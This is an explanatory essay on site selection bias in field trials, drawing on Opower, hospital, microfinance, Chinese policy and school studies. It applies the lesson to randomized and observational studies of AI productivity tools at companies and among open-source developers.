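Opower's 111 trials also show that adding volunteer sites to a study reduces site selection bias only slowly. Allcott treated all 111 sites as the population of interest and predicted their average effect from subsets of them. He chose the subsets either at random, with 1,000 draws for each subset size, or in the order the sites had actually started. The random subsets gave closer predictions at almost every size. Predictions based on the actual order weren't as accurate until all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included.

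With a standard deviation of 0.45 points across sites, a forecast from one randomly chosen site would typically miss the average by about 0.45 points, from two sites by about 0.32, and from ten by about 0.14. The first ten actual sites, which were volunteers with half a million households between them, missed it by about 0.4, so two randomly chosen sites would usually have given a better forecast.

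Having many volunteer sites helps researchers learn which site characteristics matter and adjust for them. Allcott found this adjustment unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites, it improved the forecast substantially, but choosing sites at random still did better.

Even together, the 111 sites were not representative of the country. Multiplying their average saving by national spending on electricity gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion. Adjusting for how Opower's partners differed from the other large utilities lowered Allcott's estimate to $1.45 billion. The lower estimate is still right only if the partners had no unmeasured advantages, and the unexplained part of the earlier decline is a reason to doubt that assumption.

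### Hospitals and lenders that host trials

Most fields don't have 111 trials of the same thing. An easier approach is to compare organisations that host trials with those that don't, which shows whether they differ but not how much the differences affect the results. Allcott did this for medicine and microfinance (small loans to poor people).

Of 4,653 American hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a drug trial and 1,265 had hosted a trial of a procedure such as surgery. Host hospitals were larger, more urban and in richer counties, and they offered five or six more of the 21 advanced technologies on a list. They followed good surgical practice more closely, and fewer of their patients died after heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. An operation that depends on skill and equipment would presumably do better there. But host hospitals also had more complications and infections, possibly because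 they treat sicker patients, and their patients rated doctors and nurses worse at explaining things. A treatment that depends on patients following instructions at home might therefore do worse there.

Differences between trial hospitals and other hospitals probably mattered for surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s admitted only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. John Wennberg and colleagues then studied a much wider range of hospitals and found that death rates were significantly higher at those outside the trials. They concluded that drugs might have been the better choice for some kinds of patient and hospital. An AI trial that accepts only companies with clean data and a dedicated project team has a similar entry requirement, even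 if it is unwritten.

Microfinance lenders that work with researchers are even rarer. About 2% of the 1,903 lenders in a global database had taken part in a randomized trial. They differed significantly from the rest on six of eight characteristics: they were older and larger, made smaller loans, had fewer staff and lower costs per borrower, and were more often for-profit. Allcott points out that small loans tend to have low default rates, so a new repayment scheme might look less useful at these lenders than at lenders with more defaults to prevent.

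The one attempt to measure site selection bias in this field found little of it. *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) describes this work, in which Michael Gechter and Rachael Meager studied trials of microcredit and cash transfers. Randomized trials become cheaper to run in a country once J-PAL, a research network that specialises in them, has arrived there. Gechter and Meager used this to estimate the average error of non-randomized studies, correct those studies for it, and compare the corrected results with those of the trials. The remaining gap, which is an estimate of site selection bias, was very small but noisy. The estimate also rests on an assumption about how trials that depended on J-PAL's arrival compare with trials that would have happened anyway. The result is evidence against a large bias in these two literatures, but it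 does not rule out a moderate one.

### Chinese policy pilots

Since the 1980s, the Chinese government has tried out policies in selected places before adopting them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 such pilots between 1980 and 2020 from 19,812 official documents. The body that oversees many of the important ones instructs officials to choose "fairly representative" sites, but in 80.7% of the pilots, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. The gap was statistically significant at the 10% level for about half of all pilots. In 2011, for example, the government tested a market in carbon emission permits in Beijing, Shanghai, three other large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed places in China.

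Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the pattern to the incentives of the people involved rather than to sensible testing strategy. Local politicians who still had room for promotion were more eager to host pilots, and ministers' personal connections influenced which places they picked. A manager who volunteers a department for an AI pilot in the hope of being noticed by head office has much the same incentive as those local politicians.

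Wang and Yang also found that local governments spent almost 5% more in the relevant policy area while they were hosting a pilot. This estimate compares spending in that area with spending in other areas, before and after the pilot began, in places with and without it. Spending did not rise in this way when the same policies went national. The pilots were therefore biased both because richer places hosted them and because the hosts tried harder than governments did in the national rollout. Choosing sites at random would remove only the first source of bias.

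The measured selection by wealth matters because the policies did not work equally well everywhere. When a pilot became national policy, places that resembled the pilot sites in income or in their politicians' career incentives benefited substantially more than places that didn't. The central government did not fully allow for site conditions when it chose which pilots to expand. Pilots were more likely to become national policy if their sites were unusually favourable, or if their hosts happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the test, although a windfall has no bearing on a policy's quality.

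Wang and Yang mention that Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim found only limited selection of this kind among the American states that adopt policies first. Those states act on their own initiative, whereas the Chinese pilots took place in a hierarchy in which a successful test can greatly advance a career. The size of the bias may depend on what the host stands to gain from a good result.

### School districts with smaller effects

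In American education the bias went the other way. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, listed the school districts that had taken part in 11 studies, none of which chose its districts at random. They also had results across a whole population of districts for a different programme, Reading First, which funded the teaching of reading. They estimated the effect of Reading First in all districts, estimated it again using only the districts from one of the 11 studies, and treated the difference as the bias. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012), an earlier account of the project, describes this comparison.

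On average, the effect on student achievement was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the studied districts than in the population. Bell and colleagues call this difference substantial by several standards. If a reading programme raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations across the population, a study in districts like these would find a gain of only 0.05, and a school board might reasonably decide not to adopt the programme.

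The design is clever because the districts had volunteered for other studies, so their decision to take part was not based on how much they expected Reading First to help them. The result therefore isolates differences associated with welcoming researchers. One possible explanation is Allcott's point about diminishing returns, since a district that often works with researchers may already have several good programmes.

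The design also leaves out the kind of selection that Ahlin models. A district deciding whether to join a trial of Reading First itself would have considered whether the program would help, and that might have pushed the estimate back up. An AI trial involves both kinds of selection, because the company has to be open to researchers and interested in the particular tool.

### An invitation to 150 local authorities

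Belot and James observed site selection from the first e-mail. In July 2010 they invited all 150 local authorities in England to help test whether small rewards would persuade primary-school children to eat fruit and vegetables at lunch. Children would earn a sticker for each healthy item. In one version, a child who earned four stickers in a week won a larger prize, and in the other, the prize went to the child with the most stickers in a group of four.

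Sixty-three authorities replied within a month, and 33 of them were interested. Twenty-eight agreed to collaborate, 22 suggested schools, and 12 took part. Those 12 were 8% of the authorities invited, the same share as in the job-training study. Unlike the job-training evaluators, Belot and James approached all the authorities in the same way at the same time, and had data on those that dropped out at each step.

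Early on, larger and richer authorities were more likely to be interested, as were those where fewer adults ate enough fruit and vegetables. Each extra percentage point of adults who ate the recommended amount made a positive reply about 3.6 points less likely. Authorities appear to have answered because they had the problem the study was about. Most of these differences had faded by the last step, but with only 12 participants, only a large difference would be detectable.

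Each interested authority was asked to name five typical schools, but they tended to name schools that government inspectors had rated outstanding at promoting healthy lifestyles. The same tendency leads managers to place pilots with promising teams. Here it is visible in the inspectors' ratings, which the authorities did not produce.

None of this detectably changed the results. The rewards worked about as well in schools rated outstanding as in others, and about as well in areas where adults ate little fruit as in areas where they ate more. But the estimates were imprecise, and every school in the comparison had agreed to take part. Belot and James could test whether effects varied with the characteristics that predicted joining, but not whether the schools that stayed out would have responded differently for unrecorded reasons.

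They also give a reason why selection on expected gains might look mild when it isn't. A school that was sure rewards would work could buy stickers and start immediately, without the risk of being in the control group. A school that was sure they wouldn't work had no reason to take part either. If both kinds stay away, the remaining schools may have a roughly average effect and still represent only a narrow part of the population. Something similar could happen with AI assistants, which any company can buy without joining a study. The most convinced firms may already have bought licences for everyone, the most sceptical may have said no, and the firms willing to assign access by lottery would be the undecided ones.

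One study they cite compared volunteers with people who had never had the chance to volunteer, although it concerned customers rather than organisations. A hotel chain in Belgium and the Netherlands let guests pay whatever they liked for a night's stay. Some had booked before the chain announced the offer, and others booked because of it. Pieter Gautier and Bas van der Klaauw found that those who came for the offer paid less, and that changing the posted price affected what the earlier guests paid but not what the volunteers paid. A researcher who studied only the volunteers would have concluded that posted prices do not affect what people choose to pay.

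### From a mailed letter to an AI assistant

Selection inflated the results in Opower's trials and apparently in China's pilots, deflated them in American schools, and had little detectable effect in microfinance or in the English lunch trial, so these cases don't provide a correction factor for AI studies. The direction of the bias depended on who decided to take part and why, which researchers studying an AI tool can usually find out, at least in part, by asking.

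The order in which organisations join does seem likely to carry over to AI. Opower's first customers were the easiest to interest, and its early results could be flattering even if the people running the company didn't know where the letters would work. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms in the Copilot trial in a broadly similar way. Inside a company, the first licences often go to people who write a lot of e-mail or code, just as the first letters went to heavy users of electricity, so the average gain per licence should fall as the company buys more. The exception would be a tool that becomes more useful when colleagues have it too, which was not true of the letters.

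Every Opower household received roughly the same two pages, and almost none opted out. The effect of an AI assistant varies more, because it depends on the employer's data, training and security rules and on whether staff are willing to open the program. The firms in the Copilot trial differed enormously in how often their staff did so. In List's formula, the bias grows in proportion to how much effects vary between sites. Opower's true effects had a standard deviation of about a third of the average saving. With the same strength of selection, the first tenth of sites to join would overstate the average by about 30%. If gains from AI vary between firms by as much as the average gain, as List assumes in his illustration, the average gain in the first tenth of firms would be almost double the true average. Nobody has measured that variation across firms in general, so the second figure is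 a guess at how large the bias might be.

Opower's trials also largely avoided a problem in the Copilot trial, where the control group used a similar tool anyway. A household that received no letter was very unlikely to get a neighbour comparison from anyone else.

Allcott could also treat the fall in savings as evidence about selection because the letter changed little from 2009 to 2013. An AI assistant changes several times a year. If companies that adopt in 2027 gain more than those that adopted in 2024, the later companies may be better suited to the technology, or they may be less suited to it but using a much better product. Comparing AI trials by start date, as Allcott did with the letters, would mix differences between companies with changes in the tool. Separating them would require trials at early and late adopters that run at the same time with the same version of the tool.

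## Trials of AI tools in partner companies

Opower's results showed a pattern because the company ran nearly the same trial 111 times, but most well-known trials of AI at work took place in a single company. To judge how typical the result of one of these trials is, a reader has to know who picked the company, the workers and the tasks, and what the workers used before the trial.

The age of the tool also limits how far results generalize. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the productivity studies that economists usually cite all tested first-generation tools, which complete text or answer questions in a chat. Companies now also buy agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The results from 2020 to 2024 measure the effects of early tools on early users, so a company buying an agent today can't use them to estimate its own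 gain.

### Support agents, consultants and product developers

Late in 2020, a company that sells business software began giving its customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Quartz reported that the agents could ignore the suggestions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 of these agents and found an average productivity gain of 15%. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), a review on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, adds that less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the best fifth hardly got faster and gave slightly worse service.

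The company introduced the assistant in stages, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. Cui and colleagues point out that this design lacks the protection of random assignment. If managers had started with teams that were already improving, the estimate would be too high. Support work also suits the technology unusually well, because thousands of people do the same job in writing and their past chats show how the best of them solve a problem. A support centre with mostly experienced staff should expect a productivity gain of less than 15%. *Generative AI in Action* found signs that an assistant at Alibaba disrupted the way the best agents worked.

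In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group in a lab-in-the-field experiment, where real employees did invented tasks. The researchers designed 18 tasks to resemble a consultant's ordinary day, and Cui and colleagues put the productivity gain on these at 12% to 25%. On another task, which the researchers expected to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it did worse than those who worked without it. Whether AI appeared to help therefore depended on which task the researchers chose. Estimating the gain for a whole consultancy would require knowing how much of its real work resembles each kind of task.

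*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which 791 professionals worked on real product innovation problems, with or without AI and either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Most of the participants presumably spend only part of their time inventing products, and the trial did not measure AI's effect on the rest of their work.

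### Three trials that companies ran for themselves

The coding trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Each company tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, to decide whether or how widely to adopt it. The companies offered it to their developers in different ways, then shared their data with Cui and colleagues, who call the implementation "rather ad-hoc". The tasks in the last row of the table are pull requests, batches of code that a developer submits for review.

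| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746, mostly in the United States | 320, in Southeast Asia | 3,054 |
| Offer | E-mail invitation | E-mail, training session, encouragement from managers | Invitations to everyone, in random order over about six weeks |
| Completed tasks per developer per week before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

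At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. At Accenture, where developers had training and their managers' encouragement, about 60% had adopted the AI assistant after a month or two. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, although it worked inside the software they already used.

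The 26% gain is a complier effect, so it applies to developers who used the assistant because their company offered it. If 60% of a company's developers use it and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across all developers is about 16%.

The 26% figure also averages the three companies using weights that don't reflect how many developers elsewhere work at companies like each of them. Microsoft's control group asked for access and got it in spring 2023, shortly after the reminders had begun to work. At the manufacturer, the first and last invitations were only about six weeks apart, and Accenture contributed just 320 people. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to periods when the treatment and control groups differed most in their use of the assistant, which makes the estimate more precise.

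Adjusting for differences in experience is difficult because trials have produced conflicting results. Microsoft was the only company with data on seniority, and its recent hires and junior staff completed significantly more tasks while its senior developers did not. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* describes an internal trial at Google in which Paradis and colleagues found larger effects for more experienced developers. A company with mostly senior staff would adjust the average effect down based on Microsoft's result but up based on Google's.

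### Seven workflows at one retailer

Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border online retailer added generative AI to seven of its workflows. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of each one in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of customers or products. The trials randomized customers, or products in one case, so nobody had to volunteer. But managers chose the seven workflows, prioritizing those that looked most promising on feasibility, cost and business value.

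The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable in advertising to a 16.3% increase from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of search queries each raised sales by roughly 2% to 3%. In two workflows where Fang and colleagues used other measures, sellers' success rate in payment disputes rose by 15%, and customers reported being 5.2% more satisfied with live chats that AI had translated.

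The same technical team built all seven applications, and prices stayed fixed, so differences in what the AI replaced probably explain much of the spread in results. Shoppers without the chatbot had no live help before buying, while most of the other applications competed with human work. A retailer whose staff already answer such questions should expect much less than 16.3%. The platform serves more than 100 countries in about 20 languages, and Fang and colleagues think AI is especially likely to help where language makes searching and communicating hard. A shop that sells in one language has less of that problem. Newer and less active customers responded most, so a shop with mainly loyal customers might also gain less.

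The managers did not forecast perfectly, since one of the areas they thought most promising produced no detectable gain, but they may have been right on average. By 2025 the retailer had more than 60 AI applications. If it started with the most promising ones, the later ones would bring smaller gains from the same technology, much as Opower's later customers saved less. Improvements in AI models over time could hide this decline.

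A trial inside one shop can't show how much of the extra revenue came from competitors, and Fang and colleagues say the long-run effect depends partly on whether the whole industry adopts AI. Two of the five authors consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked for it.

### One assistant at 66 firms

The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in many industries, which makes it the best available evidence on how one AI tool fares at different companies. Microsoft's marketing team found the firms, and each firm picked its own workers, from a single department or from many. Each firm had between 68 and more than 500 participants. Where firms supplied job titles, the participants were mostly early- and mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers. Participants did their normal work, and nobody told them which tasks to use Copilot for.

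Even among these early adopters, the average worker with a licence used Copilot in only 41% of weeks, and use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. One in ten licensed workers never opened it, and 1.6% used it every week. Industry averages varied less, from 27% in construction and manufacturing to 48% in telecommunications, so knowing a firm's industry helps little in predicting how much its staff would use Copilot.

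Dillon and colleagues suspect that management explains much of the difference between firms, and other evidence supports this. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 82% of employees used AI regularly at organizations whose leaders supported it, compared with 41% elsewhere. Leaders may be more supportive where AI is more useful, so the survey doesn't prove that support raises use. The same review reports that when a Microsoft division introduced Copilot, use jumped and then collapsed because staff had no protected time to learn the tool. Use recovered only after managers changed their approach.

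Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those offered Copilot saved 1.3 of those hours, or about 11%, and regular users saved 3.6, or 31%. Dillon and colleagues counted workers as regular users if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the licences arrived. The offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 divided by 3.6).

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high, because the calculation credits regular users with the entire saving. Someone who used Copilot in four weeks out of ten counts as a non-user but presumably saved some time on email, and the method adds that saving to the regular users' total. Over 90% of workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, and counting all of them as users would bring the saving per user close to 1.3 hours. The true saving for a regular user is probably between 1.3 and 3.6 hours.

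Suppose regular users save 3 hours a week and other workers save nothing. A firm where 70% of licence holders became regular users would save 2.1 hours a week per licence, while a firm where only 5% did would save 9 minutes. Both results could occur among the firms that volunteered for this trial.

The firms also seem to have used the product differently. Workers tended to use Copilot for email at firms where few used it, and were more likely to use it in video meetings too at firms where many did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that the meeting feature may be worth more when several colleagues have it. Average time in meetings barely changed, but their earlier report found that meeting time fell significantly at about as many firms as it rose. If the tool shortens meetings at some firms and lengthens them at others, the average across all 66 is a poor prediction for any one of them.

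Dillon and colleagues caution that their usage figures may not reflect broader or long-run trends. In 2023 and 2024, workers knew less about generative AI and the product was less developed, which may have lowered use.

*Who Uses AI (and How)?* also describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied many firms without recruiting any of them for a trial. They used records from the company Jellyfish on 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, and compared firms that bought licences for the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor at different times. Across all the firms, coding activity rose by 8.5% and tasks took 8.7% less time, but overall output didn't rise. Output rose at firms whose main product is software, but didn't change at retailers and banks that write software for their own use. Only about half of the engineers had begun using the tools 18 months after their firm adopted them.

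Nobody asked these 500 firms to join an experiment, so willingness to be randomized can't have affected the sample. But all of them had chosen to buy the tools, and their records were in Jellyfish's data, which probably overrepresents firms that measure their engineers' work closely. The difference between software firms and other firms is a reason for caution about the three coding trials, since most employers, unlike Microsoft, are not software companies.

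### Start-ups and small businesses

In the trials so far, a company offered AI to some workers and not to others. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) instead randomized 515 high-growth start-ups in a ten-week programme, all of which received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

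The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour did not change. These figures measure the effect of showing founders where AI might help when they already have the tools and know how to operate them. They don't measure the effect of having AI, because the comparison group had it too.

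Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few very successful firms account for much of the average gain. Kim, Kim and Koning take this as a sign that AI does more to raise what the best firms can achieve than to help marginal ones. A programme for high-growth start-ups looks for firms that might reach that top tenth. A sample of ordinary small businesses would contain fewer such firms, so its average gain could be much smaller even if every firm responded as a similar firm did in the trial.

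Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied more ordinary businesses, giving some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, chosen at random, a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp. The average effect was about zero, but *Who Uses AI (and How)?* reports that revenue rose by over 15% among owners whose businesses were already doing well, while weaker performers did about 8% worse. The mentor gave both groups similar advice, but the weaker performers chose to ask about harder, more open-ended problems, where its advice was less useful.

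Because strong performers gained 15% and the others lost 8%, the mix of owners in a trial determines whether the average is a gain or a loss. If eight out of ten participants were strong performers, the average would be a gain of 10.4%, and if only two out of ten were, it would be a loss of 3.4%. A bank that offered an AI mentor to its best customers and a charity that offered one to struggling shopkeepers could reach opposite conclusions, even if both ran perfect trials.

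### Realistic settings and willing firms

AI's measured effect on programmers' productivity is smaller in more realistic studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 estimates of this effect from 14 studies. To make different outcomes comparable, it uses Hedges' g, the gap between programmers with and without AI divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, with a small correction for small samples. The overall effect was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Of these three, only the laboratory effect differs significantly from zero.

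Setting and selection are different things, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.19 does not necessarily show how much volunteers exaggerate the benefits of AI. The setting is the conditions people work under, such as a half-hour exercise or a large old codebase with colleagues and deadlines. Selection determines which people and firms are in the study. A laboratory study of a random sample of a country's programmers would have an unrealistic setting but no selection, while a trial in which an enthusiastic software company tests a tool on its daily work has a realistic setting and possibly a great deal of selection.

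Selection can be worse in company trials than in laboratory experiments. A student decides only for herself whether to join an experiment, but in a company, managers must first agree to a trial, then choose a department, and then perhaps ask for volunteers. The company estimates in the meta-analysis come from three studies, all of firms that were willing to test AI on their own staff. Their average of 0.19 therefore describes selected firms and could be too high or too low for companies in general.

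Laboratory and company trials also differ in how much people use the tool and in what is measured. In the laboratory, people in the AI group use the tool because the study requires it. Many employees ignore a tool they receive, and Maier and colleagues note that the studies often did not control for actual use. Some of the drop is therefore probably the gap between an intent-to-treat effect and a complier effect. The laboratory studies timed people on set tasks, while for the coding trials Maier and colleagues used commits, the small changes that developers save as they work. Cui and colleagues found that commits rose by 13.6% among users, with a standard error of 10 points, a much weaker result than the 26% rise in completed tasks.

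The setting accounts for about 36% of the variation between studies, and a lot remains. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.47, larger than the average effect of 0.33. This implies that a new study of the same general kind could have a true effect anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. The average is therefore of little help to a company that wants to predict its own result.

As Maier and colleagues added newer studies, their pooled estimate stayed about the same, although the underlying models improved a great deal over the period. This doesn't show that AI's effect on programmers has stopped growing, because the most common tool in the sample was GitHub Copilot, often in its early versions, and the search for studies ended in December 2025.

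### Studies of agents

There is little randomized evidence on AI agents in companies. The registry entry for *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* describes a plan to compare different ways of building agents in a February 2026 experiment at one large enterprise, which the researchers had advised. The entry contains no results.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an earlier trial, which Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. An AI agent handled whole chats with customers while a human worker supervised and took over when it got stuck. Alibaba picked 647 support workers at random and gave 302 of them the agent, so the participants had neither volunteered nor been chosen by managers. Such random selection is unusual, and it means the result should hold for the rest of Taobao's roughly 38,000 support staff.

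But Alibaba did select the tasks, sending the agent only standardized problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats. Chats became shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to those eligible for the agent. Human workers could usually resolve a chat when the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but they were less successful when they took over after the customer had become frustrated. The same workers gave more attention to their other chats, and across all chats service became faster with no material change in quality.

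These workers were remote freelancers whom Alibaba paid per chat, with a bonus for quality. Salaried staff might respond differently to supervising an agent. The trial lasted 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after it ended, so neither customers nor workers had time to get used to the agent.

The main evidence on the coding agents of 2026 is not randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft after the company made Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI widely available. Engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 then merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (credible interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain.

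The researchers estimated what the early adopters would have done without agents, using the adopters' own earlier output and the output of engineers who never used either tool. As a check, they pretended that the agents had arrived in October 2025, and the method correctly found almost no effect (−1.1%). This makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead. The check can't rule out another change in January, such as a big product release that led adopters both to try an agent and to submit more code.

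Murphy-Hill and colleagues had data on every engineer with access to Copilot CLI, so they could also measure who chose to use it. An engineer's odds of starting in a given week were more than three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had already used it as they were if nobody had. Engineers who wrote more code beforehand were more likely to try Copilot CLI and to keep using it. Those who had used Copilot's older features were more likely to try it but less likely to keep using it.

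The 24% estimate covers only the earliest adopters who had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout. A company that gives agents to everyone would also give them to people who write little code and whose colleagues don't use agents, though it could still see large gains from some of these people. Among users, junior engineers and senior managers both increased their output by more than mid-level engineers did, which differs from the patterns in Microsoft's first trial and at Google.

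The 24% and 26% figures have different baselines. The 26% comes from the first coding trials, which compared an early assistant with no assistant. The 24% is what agents added in 2026 for Microsoft's engineers, who had already had Copilot's suggestions, chat and other features for years. A company that has never bought an AI coding tool may have more to gain from agents, or it may lack the experience that made them easy to adopt.

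Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to other companies only as far as those companies resemble Microsoft. They also disclose that their employer sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They found a gain of 25% in weeks when people used Copilot CLI, compared with 11% for Claude Code. Microsoft had given Claude Code mainly to particular divisions and individuals, so its users may have done different work from Copilot CLI users.

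Companies that develop AI are even less typical. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's own AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. Use is also growing at organizations outside OpenAI, but it is lower and more uneven. Text volume doesn't measure productivity, but the gap in use is a reason not to treat an AI developer's staff as a preview of other offices.

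### Firms that said no

Studies using several research designs have found productivity gains at a software company, a consultancy, a consumer goods manufacturer and an online retailer, so one unusual employer can't explain the results. The early tools helped many workers at the firms that tested them. How well these results generalize to other firms depends partly on how many firms declined to take part, and why.

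Five of the 66 firms in the Copilot trial left early, but Dillon and colleagues don't report how many firms Microsoft's marketing team approached. With List's illustrative values, the measured gain would be off by about 24% if the team had approached 130 firms and by about 62% if it had approached 1,300. The measured gain would be too high if the firms with the most to gain were the most likely to join, and too low if they were the least likely.

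Outsiders don't know how many companies have run their own trials of an AI tool and kept the results private. Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer shared their data after their trials, when they could already have known how the results looked. A company with a disappointing result has less reason to share its data. There is no sign that companies withheld disappointing results from coding trials, but Cui and colleagues registered their study after the fact, and the registration doesn't show how many other companies ran similar tests.

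Some companies release even less. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, an entry in a similar registry, describes a trial of AI tools among sales and support staff at a large technology firm in 2024 and 2025. The firm ran the trial, and its analysts do the calculations that Stanford researchers request. The researchers see only aggregate results, so they can't check for themselves who dropped out or how the firm chose participants.

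## Studies that observed people who declined

The results of an AI study usually include no information about the people who stayed out of it. METR's studies are an exception, because METR asked its developers what they were leaving out and why.

Its first trial, in early 2025, involved 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Simon Willison, a programmer who summarized the trial on his blog, says the developers had varying levels of exposure to AI tools. The follow-up, which began that August, had ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and the median developer had ten years' experience.

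| Developers | Number | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the follow-up data an unreliable signal of how much AI now speeds developers up, mainly because more developers had refused to work without AI. Six of the original 16 developers are also missing from the −18% figure, so part of the change from a slowdown to a speedup may reflect which developers returned.

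### How refusals and withheld tasks lower the estimate

Participants had to agree to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without AI, which slows some developers much more than others. Suppose two developers each have work that takes 40 hours with AI. If AI saves one of them 5% of the time, doing half of the work without it adds about an hour. If AI halves the other's time, doing the same adds 20 hours. Developers who gain a lot from AI therefore have the most reason to decline, and when they do, the average gain among the rest underestimates the average for all developers.

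The pay cut probably made the selection worse. METR paid by the hour, so a developer would have earned $3,000 for the 20 extra hours at the original rate of $150, but only $1,000 at $50. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI explain most of the increase in selection, and that the lower pay also contributed. Lower pay may have put off some developers who were simply busy or well paid elsewhere, and these developers could gain more or less from AI than average.

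The trial could have missed a large gain on the tasks that developers kept out of the lottery. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.75 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it, like the ones a METR participant admitted to avoiding. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a saving of 5%, however carefully it randomizes them. Another participant said that doing too much the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

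Unfinished tasks can bias the results even when tasks are randomly assigned. If developers gave up on no-AI tasks that were taking too long, the no-AI tasks they finished were the quicker ones, and AI's advantage looks smaller than it was. METR's analysis appears to adjust for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. This accounts for tasks they expected to be long, but it can't correct for the loss of tasks that turned out harder than expected.

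Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. If they counted the waiting, the trial overstates the time spent on tasks done with AI. Some said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. METR considers these problems, and the unfinished tasks, less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

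The time saved on withheld tasks may overstate AI's value to these developers. Some told METR that with agents they took on different work that suited AI's strengths. Cutting a job from 20 hours to 2 saves 18 hours only if the developer would have done the job anyway. In diaries for a Copilot pilot at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, staff estimated that Copilot saved them 2 hours per data analysis task. The estimate fell to 0.6 hours after the department adjusted for output that people didn't use and tasks they did only because they had Copilot. METR's figure is therefore more convincing as a lower bound on the time saved than on the value of the extra work.

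### Whether the refusers are right about AI

To argue for a lower bound, METR assumes that developers who expect more from AI also get more from it. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. But people can overrate a tool in general and still know which tasks it helps with most.

In the follow-up study, developers estimated before the lottery how long each task would take with and without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by a blogger writing as TFD (2026), used these forecasts to divide the tasks into two groups. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% overall. One would expect this pattern if withheld tasks had larger gains than submitted ones. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after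 some experimentation, because it made the difference larger, and gave no margin of error, so part of the gap could be chance.

TFD also estimated a separate speedup for each developer. The average was 7% in this version of the analysis and the highest was 25%.

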